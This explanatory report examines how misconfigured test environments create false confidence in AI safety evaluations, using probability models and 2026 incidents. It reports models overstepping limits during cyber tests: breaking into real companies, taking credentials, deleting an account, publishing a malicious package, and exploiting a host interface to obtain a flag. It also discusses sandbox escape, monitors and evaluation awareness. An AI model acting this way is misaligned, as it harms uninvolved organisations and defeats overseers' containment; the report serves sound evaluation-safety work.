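# Misconfigured test environments and false confidence in AI safety evaluations

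## What does a safety test take for granted about its environment?

Developers, government institutes and specialist firms run AI safety evaluations to learn whether an AI model could cause serious harm. Many of these tests now give the model a computer, on which it writes commands, runs programs and reads the results over many steps. The evaluation environment is everything the model runs in during such a test, which includes the machines, network, tools, instructions, task files, the program that marks the answer, safety filters and logs. A misconfiguration is a difference between the actual environment and the one its operators specified or described. If nobody notices the difference, the testers may have false confidence, meaning that they are more certain of a safety conclusion than the test supports.

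In the best-known cases, which became public in the summer of 2026, models under test reached the computers of real organisations over the internet. A smaller case from 2024 has most of the same elements. That September, OpenAI (2024) published the system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, for o1-preview and o1-mini. The company had tested them on more than a hundred capture-the-flag tasks, security exercises in which the solver must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of text, the flag. In one attempt, a bug in OpenAI's infrastructure kept the practice system from starting. The model could not connect, so it searched the network for the missing machine and found that a misconfiguration gave it access to a management interface on the host computer (the one running the exercise). It briefly tried to repair the broken target, failed, and then used the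 interface to start a new copy that printed the flag into a log.

The run ended with the right string, but the task was meant to measure whether the model could find and exploit a weakness in a particular program, and that program never ran. One of OpenAI's rules for choosing tasks was that each should have a working environment. The environment presumably worked when OpenAI chose this task, but it did not work in this attempt.

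OpenAI called the behaviour benign and within the range of ordinary systems administration, but it also saw elements of power seeking, since the model had gathered more resources once its goal proved impossible. OpenAI wrote that its infrastructure did not rely on the exposed layer and had stayed secure. That may well be right, but the claim concerns how OpenAI built the system, and the model's success in obtaining the flag is not evidence for or against it.

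### The parts of an environment

Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, offer a general inventory of a test apparatus. They write it as

S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R).

Here U is the tested system, E is the model of its surroundings, B is the boundary, and C is the inputs and disturbances the experimenter controls. M is the monitoring, I is the means of intervening, such as a safety relay, A is the records that survive the run, and R is the residual risk, including whatever the experiment left out. On this account, a claim needs both a description of the apparatus and a record of what happened in it. In the example of a warehouse robot, one missing calibration file can prevent an otherwise complete record of forces from supporting a claim about safe contact.

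For a language model that acts through software tools, the inventory comes down to roughly these parts:

| Part | What it is | What the testers assume |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact trained model and its settings | It is the version that the safety claim covers |
| Prompt | The written instructions | What it tells the model about the surroundings is true, and it marks the limits of the task |
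| Harness | The software that connects the model to its tools, prompt and task, and records what it does | It does not hold the model back by accident |
| Tools | Programs the model can call, such as a command line | They work, and they give no more access than planned |
| Network | Connections between the machines and to the outside | It reaches the practice targets, and beyond them only what the testers chose |
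| Task | The problem, its files and its target machines | The target starts, the intended route leads to a solution, and the answer is not lying within reach |
| Grader | The program or person that marks the result | It gives credit for the skill or conduct in question |
| Safeguards | Filters, refusal training and blocking monitors | They are on or off as the testers state |
| Logging | Transcripts and network records | It is complete, and somebody reads it |

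Test results can change considerably with assumptions that seem too obvious to state, such as which version of the model is tested and which harness it runs in. On OpenAI's capture-the-flag set, a near-final version of o1-preview solved 26.7% of the high-school tasks and 2.5% of the professional ones, while the final version solved 43.0% and 7.3%. The harness can matter as much. METR, a research nonprofit that tests models for dangerous autonomy, had early access to o1-preview, and OpenAI included its findings in the system card. On METR's tasks, the model did worse than publicly available models with a basic harness, but about as well as the best of them with a slightly adapted one. METR concluded that it could not put a confident upper limit on what the model could do.

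When a test gives a model tools and network access, testers have to consider isolation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, develops much of its testing software in the open, including *Inspect*, a framework for assembling evaluations from datasets, agents, tools and scorers. Inspect handles a model's request to use a tool in its own main process, but AISI's *Sandboxing* explains that the work itself, such as running a command, very often needs a sandbox. This is a separate, isolated computer environment that should limit what the model's actions can reach. The harness sits outside the sandbox and sends commands in.

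AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* separates three axes of isolation. Tooling isolation restricts which tools the model has and whether it can run code. Host isolation should stop it from breaking into the machine underneath. Network isolation controls which outside systems it can connect to. A sandbox can be strong on one axis and weak on another, so a model that can't break into the host may still have internet access. No kind of isolation guarantees that the model learns nothing about where it is. In April 2026, AISI described a sandboxed agent that worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator despite some countermeasures.

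### Capability, propensity and containment

Testers use these environments to support three kinds of claim. Capability evaluations support claims about what a model can do when it tries, and propensity evaluations support claims about what it tends to do when it has a choice. The third kind, a containment claim, is that the model's actions will stay inside the boundary whatever it attempts, so it is about the environment as well as the model.

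The difference between capability and propensity matters because harm can come about in more than one way. For GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, OpenAI named two pathways to severe cyber harm: malicious people use the model, or the model takes unauthorised action itself. Capability is relevant to both, and propensity mainly to the second. As evidence on propensity, OpenAI reported a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra was flagged for more serious misaligned behaviour roughly half as often as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI acknowledged that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, limits what such results show.

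Evaluators often treat containment as a condition of the test rather than a result, which makes it easy to leave unexamined. One exception is SandboxEscapeBench, a set of tasks AISI introduced in March 2026 to measure whether agents can break out of their sandboxes.

The three claims depend on different parts of the environment. A finding that a model cannot do something depends on a working target, adequate tools and a harness that suits the model. A finding that a model behaves well depends on the prompt and the surroundings, since these determine how the model interprets its situation. A finding that a model is contained depends on the network and host boundaries, and a capability score gives little information about those boundaries.

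Capability tests also make containment harder, because laboratories often run them with safeguards off. The main safeguard is the classifier, a separate filter that detects or blocks dangerous requests or actions. If a classifier stops an attack halfway, the score measures the model and the filter together, and nobody learns what the model would have done without it. Developers want to know this partly to decide how strong the filter has to be, and partly because the filter may fail. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique for getting past the best-defended systems.

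"Safeguards off" covers several settings, and a result is hard to interpret unless the testers say which one they used. For the o1 tests, OpenAI used "pre-mitigation" models, which were research versions without the release candidates' additional safety training. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a milder setting. Its Claude models ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring against misuse but kept their safety training, unlike the "helpful-only" versions that Anthropic sometimes tests. In the 2026 evaluation that led to a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI left out its deployed cyber safeguards, its system prompts and its automatic review.

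Such settings make sense for measurement, but the environment must then prevent harm that the safeguards would otherwise help prevent. Anthropic accepts this, writing that the practice is safe only if the evaluation is properly contained. It believes that its ordinary safeguards would have blocked what its models did in the incidents it disclosed.

### Capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges

Most of the incidents of 2026 happened in one of two kinds of security exercise. In a typical capture-the-flag task, the testers put the flag on a second machine that runs vulnerable software, and the solver has to exploit that software over the network to read the flag. Other tasks give the solver an encrypted flag or a program with a flaw to find. The model receives a fictional scenario and a goal, and Anthropic's version does not specify a method. The scenario often includes realistic details because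 testers want to know what the model could do in real settings. Anthropic points out that a target that looks real is therefore not a clear sign to the model that it has left the exercise.

Marking only involves checking whether the submitted string matches the flag. OpenAI gave its o1 models twelve attempts at each task, with up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt, and reported the share of tasks they completed in at least one attempt. A correct string proves that the model obtained the flag, but not how. According to OpenAI, most of the solutions that the o1 models found were shortcuts that the contest organisers had not foreseen. Those shortcuts still solved the task as it stood, whereas obtaining the flag from the broken target did not.

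A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines. Capture-the-flag tasks tend to test single skills, whereas attacking a company means chaining dozens of steps across many computers. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a range called "The Last Ones", which imitates a corporate network and has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Because the steps are separate, testers can give partial credit. In April 2026 Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed the whole range in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model. A month later AISI reported that a newer version of the model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts.

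Partial credit shows where a model stopped, which can affect how to interpret a failure. Mythos Preview at first could not finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", built around operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range, so AISI warned against concluding that the model was weak at attacking operational technology. The newer version finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

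Ranges are also easier than most real networks in some respects. AISI's ranges had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. The institute therefore limited its finding to small, weakly defended systems that an attacker already has access to. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the American research organisation RAND, similarly argues that tests need defenders who can detect and counter an attack, though it notes that such tests are much more complex and expensive to run.

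A cyber range needs to limit agents through its instructions as well as its network. OpenAI (2026) describes an AISI exercise whose prompt named the networks that the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that they were not. AISI meant to authorise attacks on the simulated networks only. It had also given the agents live internet access for downloading tools, without telling them which uses were allowed.

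### Misconfigurations, choices, escapes and overreach

When a model under test touches something outside its exercise, people tend to say that it "escaped". That word covers four different situations.

In a misconfiguration, the operators believe something false about the test environment. Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that it had no internet access, but the machines at Anthropic's testing partner, the security firm Irregular, did have access, and neither company knew. The models reached the internet through this open connection.

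AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that the institute had deliberately switched internet access on and the developers' classifiers off, and that no model escaped its sandbox. On these two points the environment was as its operators described it. Their mistake was in judging the risk, which AISI had considered acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit quickly enough. An audit that only compares the settings with the specification would find nothing wrong with deliberately permissive settings.

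In a true escape, the model breaks through a barrier by exploiting a software flaw that the operators did not know about. OpenAI's models did this in July 2026 on their way to Hugging Face. Checking that every setting matches the plan does not rule out such an escape, because the plan relies on software that may have undiscovered flaws.

Finally, a model can act outside its authorised scope in an environment that works as intended. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software the victim trusts) more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such a result is a valid finding about the model.

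Real incidents mix these. In AISI's case, the agents overstepped their scope in a permissive environment, and in a number of runs a misconfigured prompt also led them to believe, wrongly, that no solution existed within the rules. The prompt doesn't fully explain the conduct, because AISI also saw it in some runs where the agent had the instructions it needed. Anthropic likewise concedes that no perfectly sharp line separates a failure in how the test was operated from a failure of the model's alignment, meaning its disposition to act as its developers intend. It places its own incidents closer to an operational failure. As the developer, Anthropic has an interest in that reading, but the open network path supports it.

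Sorting these cases matters because they need different remedies. An open path needs to be closed, a permissive choice needs to be reconsidered for each stronger model, an unknown flaw calls for more barriers behind the one that broke, and overreach calls for changing the model or supervising it more closely. A laboratory that mistakes the use of an open path for an ingenious escape will overrate its model's skill and may leave the path open for the next test.

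## How does a fault in the environment turn into a false conclusion?

A safety conclusion depends on both the test result and an assumption about the test environment. If a model fails ten attack tasks, the testers can infer that it can't carry out such attacks only by assuming that the environment was as described. If that assumption is false, the conclusion doesn't follow, however carefully the testers recorded the result.

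Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, analysed the same problem in estimates of catastrophic risk, such as the risk from particle colliders. An expert who calculates the probability of a disaster really gives its probability on condition that the calculation and the theory behind it are sound. With X for the disaster and A for a sound argument, the full probability is

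P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed. Suppose the chance of disaster is one in a thousand if the argument is flawed. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

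In a safety test, A is the premise that the environment was as described. At the extreme, a claim that escape is impossible means that P(X | A), the probability of escape given that premise, is zero. Ord and colleagues point out that the real probability can still be above zero. A network diagram with no route to the internet shows only that a model could not leave the network as drawn.

They also consider the objection that extra doubt could just as well lower the risk as raise it. They accept this for estimates in general but not for extremely low ones, where almost any other figure would be higher. AI test results are seldom that extreme, so the objection has more force here, and evaluators have to work out the direction of the error for each fault.

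### Six faults and three kinds of claim

The table lists six common faults. For each one, it shows the likely direction of the error in claims about capability, propensity and containment if the testers don't notice the fault.

| Fault | Estimate of the model's capability | Estimate of its conduct | Estimate of containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet open, though the testers believe it closed | Usually too high: the model can look up help or answers | Either way: testers may take real attacks for moves in the exercise, or the use of an open path for a deliberate escape | Too high: the boundary has a hole |
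| Tool missing or broken | Too low | Usually too favourable: the model lacks the means to misbehave | Too high: the model cannot try the boundary properly |
| Task unsolvable | Too low | Usually too unfavourable: the model has more reason to leave the intended route | Too high if the model gives up early |
| Answer reachable | Too high | Either way: an easy answer removes the occasion for misconduct, or testers count a permitted lookup as cheating | Too high: the model has no need to try the boundary |
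| Monitor off | Too high if shortcuts go unnoticed, otherwise little affected | Too favourable | Too high |
| False statement in the prompt | Usually too low: the model may ignore a route that exists | Either way: the model acts on a wrong picture of its situation | Too high if the model believes there is no way out and does not look for one |

The evidence is best for the capability column. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read hundreds of agents' logs, compared them with published evaluation reports, and sorted the faults by whether they raised or lowered the score. Agents scored too high when, for example, they found the flags for capture-the-flag tasks in online blogs. They scored too low when the environment hindered them. In some of the work the researchers reviewed, tool-use errors accounted for more than half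 of all failed tasks, and adding a missing tool often improved performance by more than 10%.

In safety decisions, a score that is too low is usually worse than one that is too high, because a developer may conclude that a dangerous model needs few safeguards. The opposite error is more likely to waste time and money.

A reachable answer does not always distort the score. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* that a score supports a capability claim only while success requires the intended capability. In their audit method, they first look for an exposure, such as a public solution, then determine how the agent used it, and only then assess whether the score is misleading. Kirgis and colleagues cite a run in which OpenAI's model o3 tried and failed to find a solution that had leaked into the task's metadata. The leak did not raise the score, but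 the attempt is still evidence about the model's conduct.

The cells on conduct are less certain because they rest on reasoning and a handful of incidents. AISI sees good reason to think that near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions. If a fault in the environment makes a task impossible, the model's transgressions are still real, but the testers will overestimate how often it would commit them on a working task.

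All the errors in the containment column lead to too much confidence. Containment means that the model does not cross a boundary, but a model that lacks tools, gives up early or finds the answer at once never tests that boundary. The testers then see the same clean record that a strong boundary would produce.

Whether a setting counts as a fault can depend on the claim being made. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a tight limit on how much text an agent may process. If the limit stops the agent halfway, it distorts a claim about the agent's general ability to carry out cyberattacks, but not a claim about what the agent can do within that limit.

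### A failed run in a doubtful environment

Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence, shows how much it matters that an environment may be faulty. All the inputs in the following example are invented.

Before the test, the testers think there is a 30% chance that a model has some dangerous capability. A model with the capability succeeds in 90% of runs in a sound environment and never succeeds in a broken one. A model without the capability fails in both. The testers run the task once, and the model fails.

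If the environment is certainly sound, a capable model had a 10% chance of failing, so the probability that the model has the capability is now

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.03 / 0.73 = 4.1%.

Now suppose there was a 20% chance that the environment was broken. A capable model would then have failed with a probability of 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28, and the calculation becomes

(0.3 × 0.28) / (0.3 × 0.28 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.084 / 0.784 = 10.7%.

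The testers observed the same failure in both cases, but the remaining probability of a dangerous capability is about 2.6 times as high in the second. Testers who report 4.1% in the second case have false confidence even if the environment was sound, because they had no grounds for being certain that it was.

A reachable answer has the opposite effect, because it lets a model pass without the capability being tested. If only models with the capability can pass, a single pass proves that the model has it. But if there is a 20% chance that the model can reach the answer, and any model would pass in that case, a single pass leaves only a 66% probability that the model has the capability.

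### Why repeating the test does not help much

Rerunning a test after a doubtful failure helps rule out bad luck, because a capable model that fails one run in ten will rarely fail twice in a row. But it doesn't help with a common-cause fault, which is a single fault that all the runs share, such as a target program that can't start.

The table continues the example, on the assumption that the environment is either sound for all runs or broken for all of them. Each cell gives the probability that the model has the capability, given that it failed every run.

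| Failed runs | Environment certainly sound | 2% chance that it is broken | 20% chance that it is broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1% | 4.8% | 10.7% |
| 2 | 0.43% | 1.3% | 8.2% |
| 10 | about 4 in 100 billion | 0.85% | 7.9% |

In the right-hand column, the second run brings a modest improvement and the next eight bring hardly any. With a prior probability π and a chance f of a shared fault, the result can never fall below

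πf / (πf + 1 − π),

which here is 7.9%. A check of the environment that cuts the chance of a fault from 20% to 2% brings the figure after ten runs down to about 0.85%, which no number of extra runs could do. One such check is a control, a run whose correct outcome the testers know in advance.

The 20% fault rate is harmful mainly because the runs share the fault. If each of the ten runs had an independent 20% chance of breaking, ten failures would leave a probability of only about one in a million.

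In practice, runs share the machine image, the network rules, the grader and much else. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) lists shared state, stored data left over from earlier runs and exhausted resources among the things that destroy the independence of trials. A faulty grader can also affect many runs at once. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a case from OSWorld, a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, in which broken selectors in the grading code led to a 28% underestimate of performance on tasks that used the Chrome browser. A grader of this kind is deterministic, so getting the same verdict again is no evidence that the verdict is right.

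Failed runs also raise the probability that the environment is broken. In the example, ten failures raise it from 20% to 26%. The increase is much larger if the testers had good reason to expect success. If their prior probability that the model has the capability is 90% instead of 30%, ten failures leave a 71% probability that the environment is broken and a 64% probability that the model has the capability. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* advises evaluators who see no passes across many trials to suspect the task or the grader before they conclude that the model is incapable.

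A long record of trouble-free use is weaker evidence than it seems. Ord and colleagues mention a search routine in Java's standard libraries that had a bug for nine years before anyone found it, because the bug appeared only with very large lists. Similarly, a gap in a network may have no effect until a model is capable enough to look for it.

More evidence reduces the doubt to the extent that it is independent of the first test. If another organisation repeats the test in the same vendor's environment, the result adds little evidence about whether that environment works. A test in an environment that other people built adds more, though two teams can make the same mistake.

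The common cause can also lie in the model. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that infers it is being tested and then follows one strategy throughout. Every observation then depends on that strategy, which limits how much evaluators can learn in total, however many kinds of test they combine.

### What silence from a monitor is worth

Safety claims often rest on an event not happening, for example that no agent tried to leave its sandbox in a thousand runs. Medical researchers have the same problem when a side effect does not occur during a trial. Under their "rule of three", if none of n patients has the side effect, the upper limit for its probability is about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

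The rule follows from the probability of seeing no alerts. If an event happens with probability p in each of n independent runs, and the monitor always catches it, that probability is (1 − p)ⁿ. It falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a higher rate would probably have produced at least one alert. A thousand runs without an alert therefore support the claim that the event happens in no more than about 0.3% of runs.

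*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, tells them to ask how thorough the methods of detection were, as well as how many patients took part and for how long. The calculation can include this. In surveys of animal and human disease, as *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection* sets out, the probability that a sampled individual tests positive is

p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp).

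Se is the test's sensitivity, the share of true cases it catches, and Sp is its specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly clears. If a monitor has no false alarms, the second term is zero. If it catches a share s of the events, the probability of an alarm in any run is p × s, and the upper limit becomes about 3/(n × s).

If a monitor reports no events in a thousand runs, the upper limit on the event rate is 0.6% when the monitor catches half of the events, 3% when it catches a tenth, and 30% when it catches a hundredth. If the monitor is off, it catches none, so the runs give no limit.

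This version assumes that the monitor misses each event independently. It may instead have been off for the whole series, which is again a common-cause fault. If there is a 2% chance of that, the limit rises only slightly, to about 3.5/n. But if the chance is 5% or more, the probability of recording no events is at least 5% whatever the event rate, so the quiet runs can't rule out any rate at 95% confidence.

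False alarms can help testers notice a broken monitor. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs, the chance that it flags none of a thousand such runs is about 1 in 23,000. Testers who see no flags in that many runs should suspect that the monitor is not working.

The share s also depends on what the monitor looks for. In AISI's incident, a general security monitor raised the alarm after an agent sent data through Tor, an anonymity network. AISI then reviewed all 122 runs and found unsanctioned actions in 10. A monitor that flags unusual traffic may detect Tor reliably but often miss deceptive messages on ordinary websites, so a single figure for its sensitivity would be misleading.

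*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* contains a theorem that, below a certain harm rate, no feasible number of independent trials can make a harmless record informative evidence of safety, even with a reliable monitor. A weak monitor raises this threshold, since n runs watched with sensitivity s provide only about as much evidence as n × s properly watched runs.

Readers also need to know how many trials the testers ran. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that a reported 0% does not establish a count of exactly zero unless the testers give that number or explain how they rounded. Four events in a thousand runs also round to 0% when results are given in whole percentages.

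### Over-read results and invalid evidence

In *AI Sandboxes*, Singh and colleagues give an account without probabilities, in which a test result supports a conclusion about real use only as far as certain assumptions justify it. They sort these assumptions into six groups: fidelity to the real setting, coverage of the relevant situations, observability, containment, transfer to real use, and governance (who reviews the records and how the records enter a decision). They say the reasoning can go wrong either because someone reads too much into sound evidence or because the evidence itself is invalid.

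To limit over-reading, they propose a weakest-link rule. Reviewers list every dimension of evidence that a claim D cannot do without, and grade each one as strong, moderate, weak or absent. The claim's grade is then capped at the lowest of these:

L(D) = min e(d),

where e(d) is the grade of dimension d. Insufficient public evidence counts as absent.

One of their worked cases concerns agents in WebArena and ToolSandbox, two test suites with self-hosted websites and simulated tools. The overstated claim is that an agent that completes the tasks can safely use tools on people's real accounts. The records may be complete and the runs repeatable, but the tests don't establish that permission controls would contain the agent's authority over a real account. Containment is therefore graded "absent", and so is the whole claim. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that the agent completes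 tasks with the tools and permissions it had in the sandbox.

More runs would not raise that grade, for much the same reason they did not help in the Bayesian example. The rule is cruder than Bayes' rule, and Singh and colleagues state that it gives no probability of safety. But nobody has to invent a figure such as 20% to use it.

In this account, evidence becomes invalid when a change to the apparatus or its records leads a reviewer to give a higher grade than the facts warrant. This creates false assurance only if the lowest grade also rises, because otherwise the other weak points would still limit the claim. The formal condition compares the grade the reviewer infers with the grade that is warranted. It doesn't require an attacker, so it would apply to a forgotten network rule as well as a forged log.

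Their threat taxonomy is narrower, because each of its ten classes begins with an actor. The actors include a misaligned model, an outside attacker, an insider who alters records, a supplier of compromised software and a participant who games a benchmark. Some are not hostile, such as people who handle private data carelessly and decision-makers who treat a narrow experiment as proof that a system is ready for use.

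The taxonomy covers some of the six faults in the first table much better than others. For the open internet connection, the class on misaligned models covers a model that misuses its access, and Singh and colleagues recommend egress tests, which check for routes out of the sandbox. They mention the mistake that left the connection open only as a residual risk, noting that misconfiguration can bypass the intended isolation. The classes on misaligned models and benchmark gaming partly cover answers that the model can reach. The controls include a separate entry on invalid monitors, which recommends checking their health.

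The framework has no separate class for the missing tool, the unsolvable task or the false statement in the prompt, and none of its fifteen dimensions of measurement covers whether the task can be solved. Part of the reason may be that Singh and colleagues write mainly about robots, vehicles and industrial plants. Another reason is that people who build threat models look for someone who could cause or exploit a failure, whereas a missing tool is usually an accident that benefits nobody.

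A team that used the ten classes as its only checklist would therefore tend to overlook the faults that make a dangerous model look incapable. The six groups of assumptions can cover these faults, but testers would have to think of the specific assumptions themselves. For example, they could state under fidelity that the target starts and that the intended route leads to a solution.

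## How did models told they were offline reach real companies in Irregular's tests?

In 2026, several of these faults occurred together in exercises built by Irregular, a security start-up that simulates cyberattacks for the leading AI laboratories. The laboratories use the results to judge a model before release. Irregular's test environment was connected to the internet, although the laboratories believed the connection was closed. Models from at least two laboratories were falsely told they were offline, and in some runs the target machine stopped working. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into the systems of real organisations.

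### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic published its first account on 30 July, describing three incidents in six runs. On 9 September it added a fourth, from January, which its first search of the records had missed. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, Irregular had built all four exercises. They were capture-the-flag tasks, and each prompt told Claude that it had no internet access. Anthropic acknowledged in its longer September assessment that none of the prompts specified which systems were in scope.

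In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attempted the same exercise, which was to find the name of a particular user of a fictional company's chat application. The fictional company had nearly the same name as a real company with a live website. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model attacked the intended target for about 1,800 actions without finding the flag. It then searched for anything else that belonged to the fictional company and found the real one. Across the four runs, the model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic wrote in September that the model also changed user records and deleted an account.

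Claude Mythos 5 caused harm less directly, through a malicious Python package. It found a document with instructions for the fictional company's new developers to install a package that didn't exist on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. The model had already reached the internet with credentials it found inside the exercise, and it published a malicious package under the missing name and waited for the target to install it. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already run it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security vendors that install new packages to check them. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that vendor's live database.

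An internal research model worked on its task as intended until the environment shut down the target machine at its 24-hour limit. The model then looked for its target elsewhere, scanned roughly 9,000 hosts and broke into one company's application with basic techniques. It stopped when it recognised the company as real. Anthropic's seven runs each lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so such a limit could easily expire during one.

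In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 cut off its own target by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. It recognised the problem and tried to end the task with a command, but the command failed because Anthropic's harness was misconfigured. The model tried to give up seven more times, but it also looked for other ways to finish. It found the same route to the internet as the research model and took over a third party's machine, where it collected credentials and read one person's private information.

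The models do not appear to have captured the flag in any of the four runs that Anthropic describes in detail, so a simple score would show four failures, but the reasons differed. In July, Anthropic described Opus 4.7 as struggling to reach its target, but the September account shows that it reached the target and could not solve the task, which is evidence about its capability. The research model and Opus 4.6 lost their targets partway through, so their failures are weak evidence about whether they could have finished.

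The Mythos 5 result is also hard to interpret because Anthropic was using the exercise to assess its model but was still unsure in September whether publishing the package was the intended solution, though it thought this was plausible. If it was, a sealed environment would have needed a simulated registry to make the task solvable.

A working way to quit the task might have prevented some of the harm. Anthropic later replayed the research model's run with added instructions that let it end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was down.

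### The same fault at OpenAI, Meta and Google

Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July, and OpenAI published its account on 4 August. Its models had also been told they had no internet access. In one test, the fictional target's name matched a real domain, and the model exploited a basic weakness in the real website, then found and used credentials for operating the site. OpenAI did not name the model. It relayed Irregular's finding of no known impact beyond the site's own data, but the audit was still under way.

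Meta confirmed a case the same week but gave few details. The New York Times' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* quotes the company as saying its models had breached another organisation in a similar way to the earlier cases. Meta promised a full retrospective once it had all the facts.

Google's case became public only on 18 September, when the company confirmed a report in the Wall Street Journal. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May. One had the same name as the fictional target, and the model guessed a password. In the other two cases, it searched the web and found the companies' credentials in public repositories. Google says the model stopped each time it identified the company as real.

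Irregular informed Google at the end of July, about seven weeks before the public confirmation. Google saw no need to disclose the incident publicly because the model had done no damage, but it made sure that the three companies knew. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google also argued that its safety checks had worked as intended. That argument covers what the model did after it entered the accounts, when the network boundary had already failed. The fact that the model then stopped does not show that the boundary works.

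Models from different laboratories probably attacked the same real company. Irregular writes in its post-mortem, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, that different models targeted the matching domain and that the incident involved "a few" of its customers. Anthropic also noticed user accounts in the victim's system whose names referred to capture-the-flag exercises, and it suspects other AI instances left them there.

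Press reports have sometimes confused these cases with others. For example, The Irish Times counts the break-in at Hugging Face among the Irregular incidents, but OpenAI states that it was separate. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction stating that the Claude models did not "escape" their environment. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports a statement from Irregular that no model escaped in any of the cases known by early August.

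### Where the accounts differ

Irregular published its post-mortem in August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had made their cases public. It differs from Anthropic's accounts on several points:

| Point | Anthropic | Irregular |
|---|---|---|
| Number of scenarios | Four different exercises in one vendor's environment | A "single evaluation scenario" behind all the disclosures |
| Where the model could look | The prompts set no limit | The instructions gave the target's name and its internal addresses |
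| Why the internet was open | A misunderstanding between the companies left a misconfiguration that neither knew about | The firm made access available unintentionally |
| Extent | Four incidents in seven runs | No total; incidents in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations |
| What it shows about the models | An operational failure and, since the September assessment, also misaligned behaviour | Nothing notable about any specific model |

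The disagreement about scenarios depends partly on what Irregular means by "scenario". The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reports that, before the post-mortem, the company's spokesperson called the known cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". That fits Anthropic's description of several exercises that shared one environment. Irregular also writes that the issues arose in one of its most sophisticated evaluation "sets", and one set could contain all of Anthropic's exercises.

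But the post-mortem describes only one exercise in detail. In it, a malicious employee of a medium-sized company tries to get sensitive data from a production database, and the company's invented name turned out to match a real domain. The matching name does not explain the Python package or the research model that scanned the internet after its target had shut down, and choosing a better one would not have prevented either incident.

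Google's account does not fully match Irregular's either. Irregular mentions one instance in which a model went to a site with a similar name and obtained publicly posted credentials, but Google confirmed two companies whose credentials Gemini had found in public repositories. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that the model found those repositories by searching for the company's name, so both breaches may well have come from the same exercise despite the different counts.

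The two statements about the prompt can both be true. A prompt can give a model its target's internal address without forbidding it to look elsewhere. Irregular correctly stresses that models went to the real domain without being told to, but this leaves open whether they were told not to. Anthropic now thinks Claude probably would not have gone onto the internet at all if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope.

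The least clear part is why the connection was open. Anthropic describes the cause both as a "misunderstanding", which suggests that it and Irregular had different ideas of what they had agreed, and as an unnoticed misconfiguration, which suggests a technical slip that went against what both wanted. A misunderstanding with Anthropic alone is unlikely, because by OpenAI's account its tests were also meant to be isolated and its models were also falsely told they were offline. Either the same misunderstanding arose with at least two customers, or the environment differed from what Irregular itself believed. None of the companies has published the specification that would settle this.

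The low rate of incidents is less reassuring than it may seem. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, which is consistent with Irregular's figure. But the two figures may not be comparable, because the review covered many runs outside Irregular's environment and Irregular does not define an "advanced simulation". Both figures also count how often a model used the open connection to attack somebody. A claim about containment depends on how often the connection was open, which neither figure shows.

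Anthropic has revised its first account of the models' behaviour. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models had written that they believed the targets were simulated. In September it conceded that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis, and it now sees biased reasoning and recklessness as well. It still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Irregular thinks the case reveals little about any particular model because the real website's security was so weak that most frontier models could break into it. That argument is about the models' capabilities and does not address their inclinations, which are the subject of Anthropic's revision.

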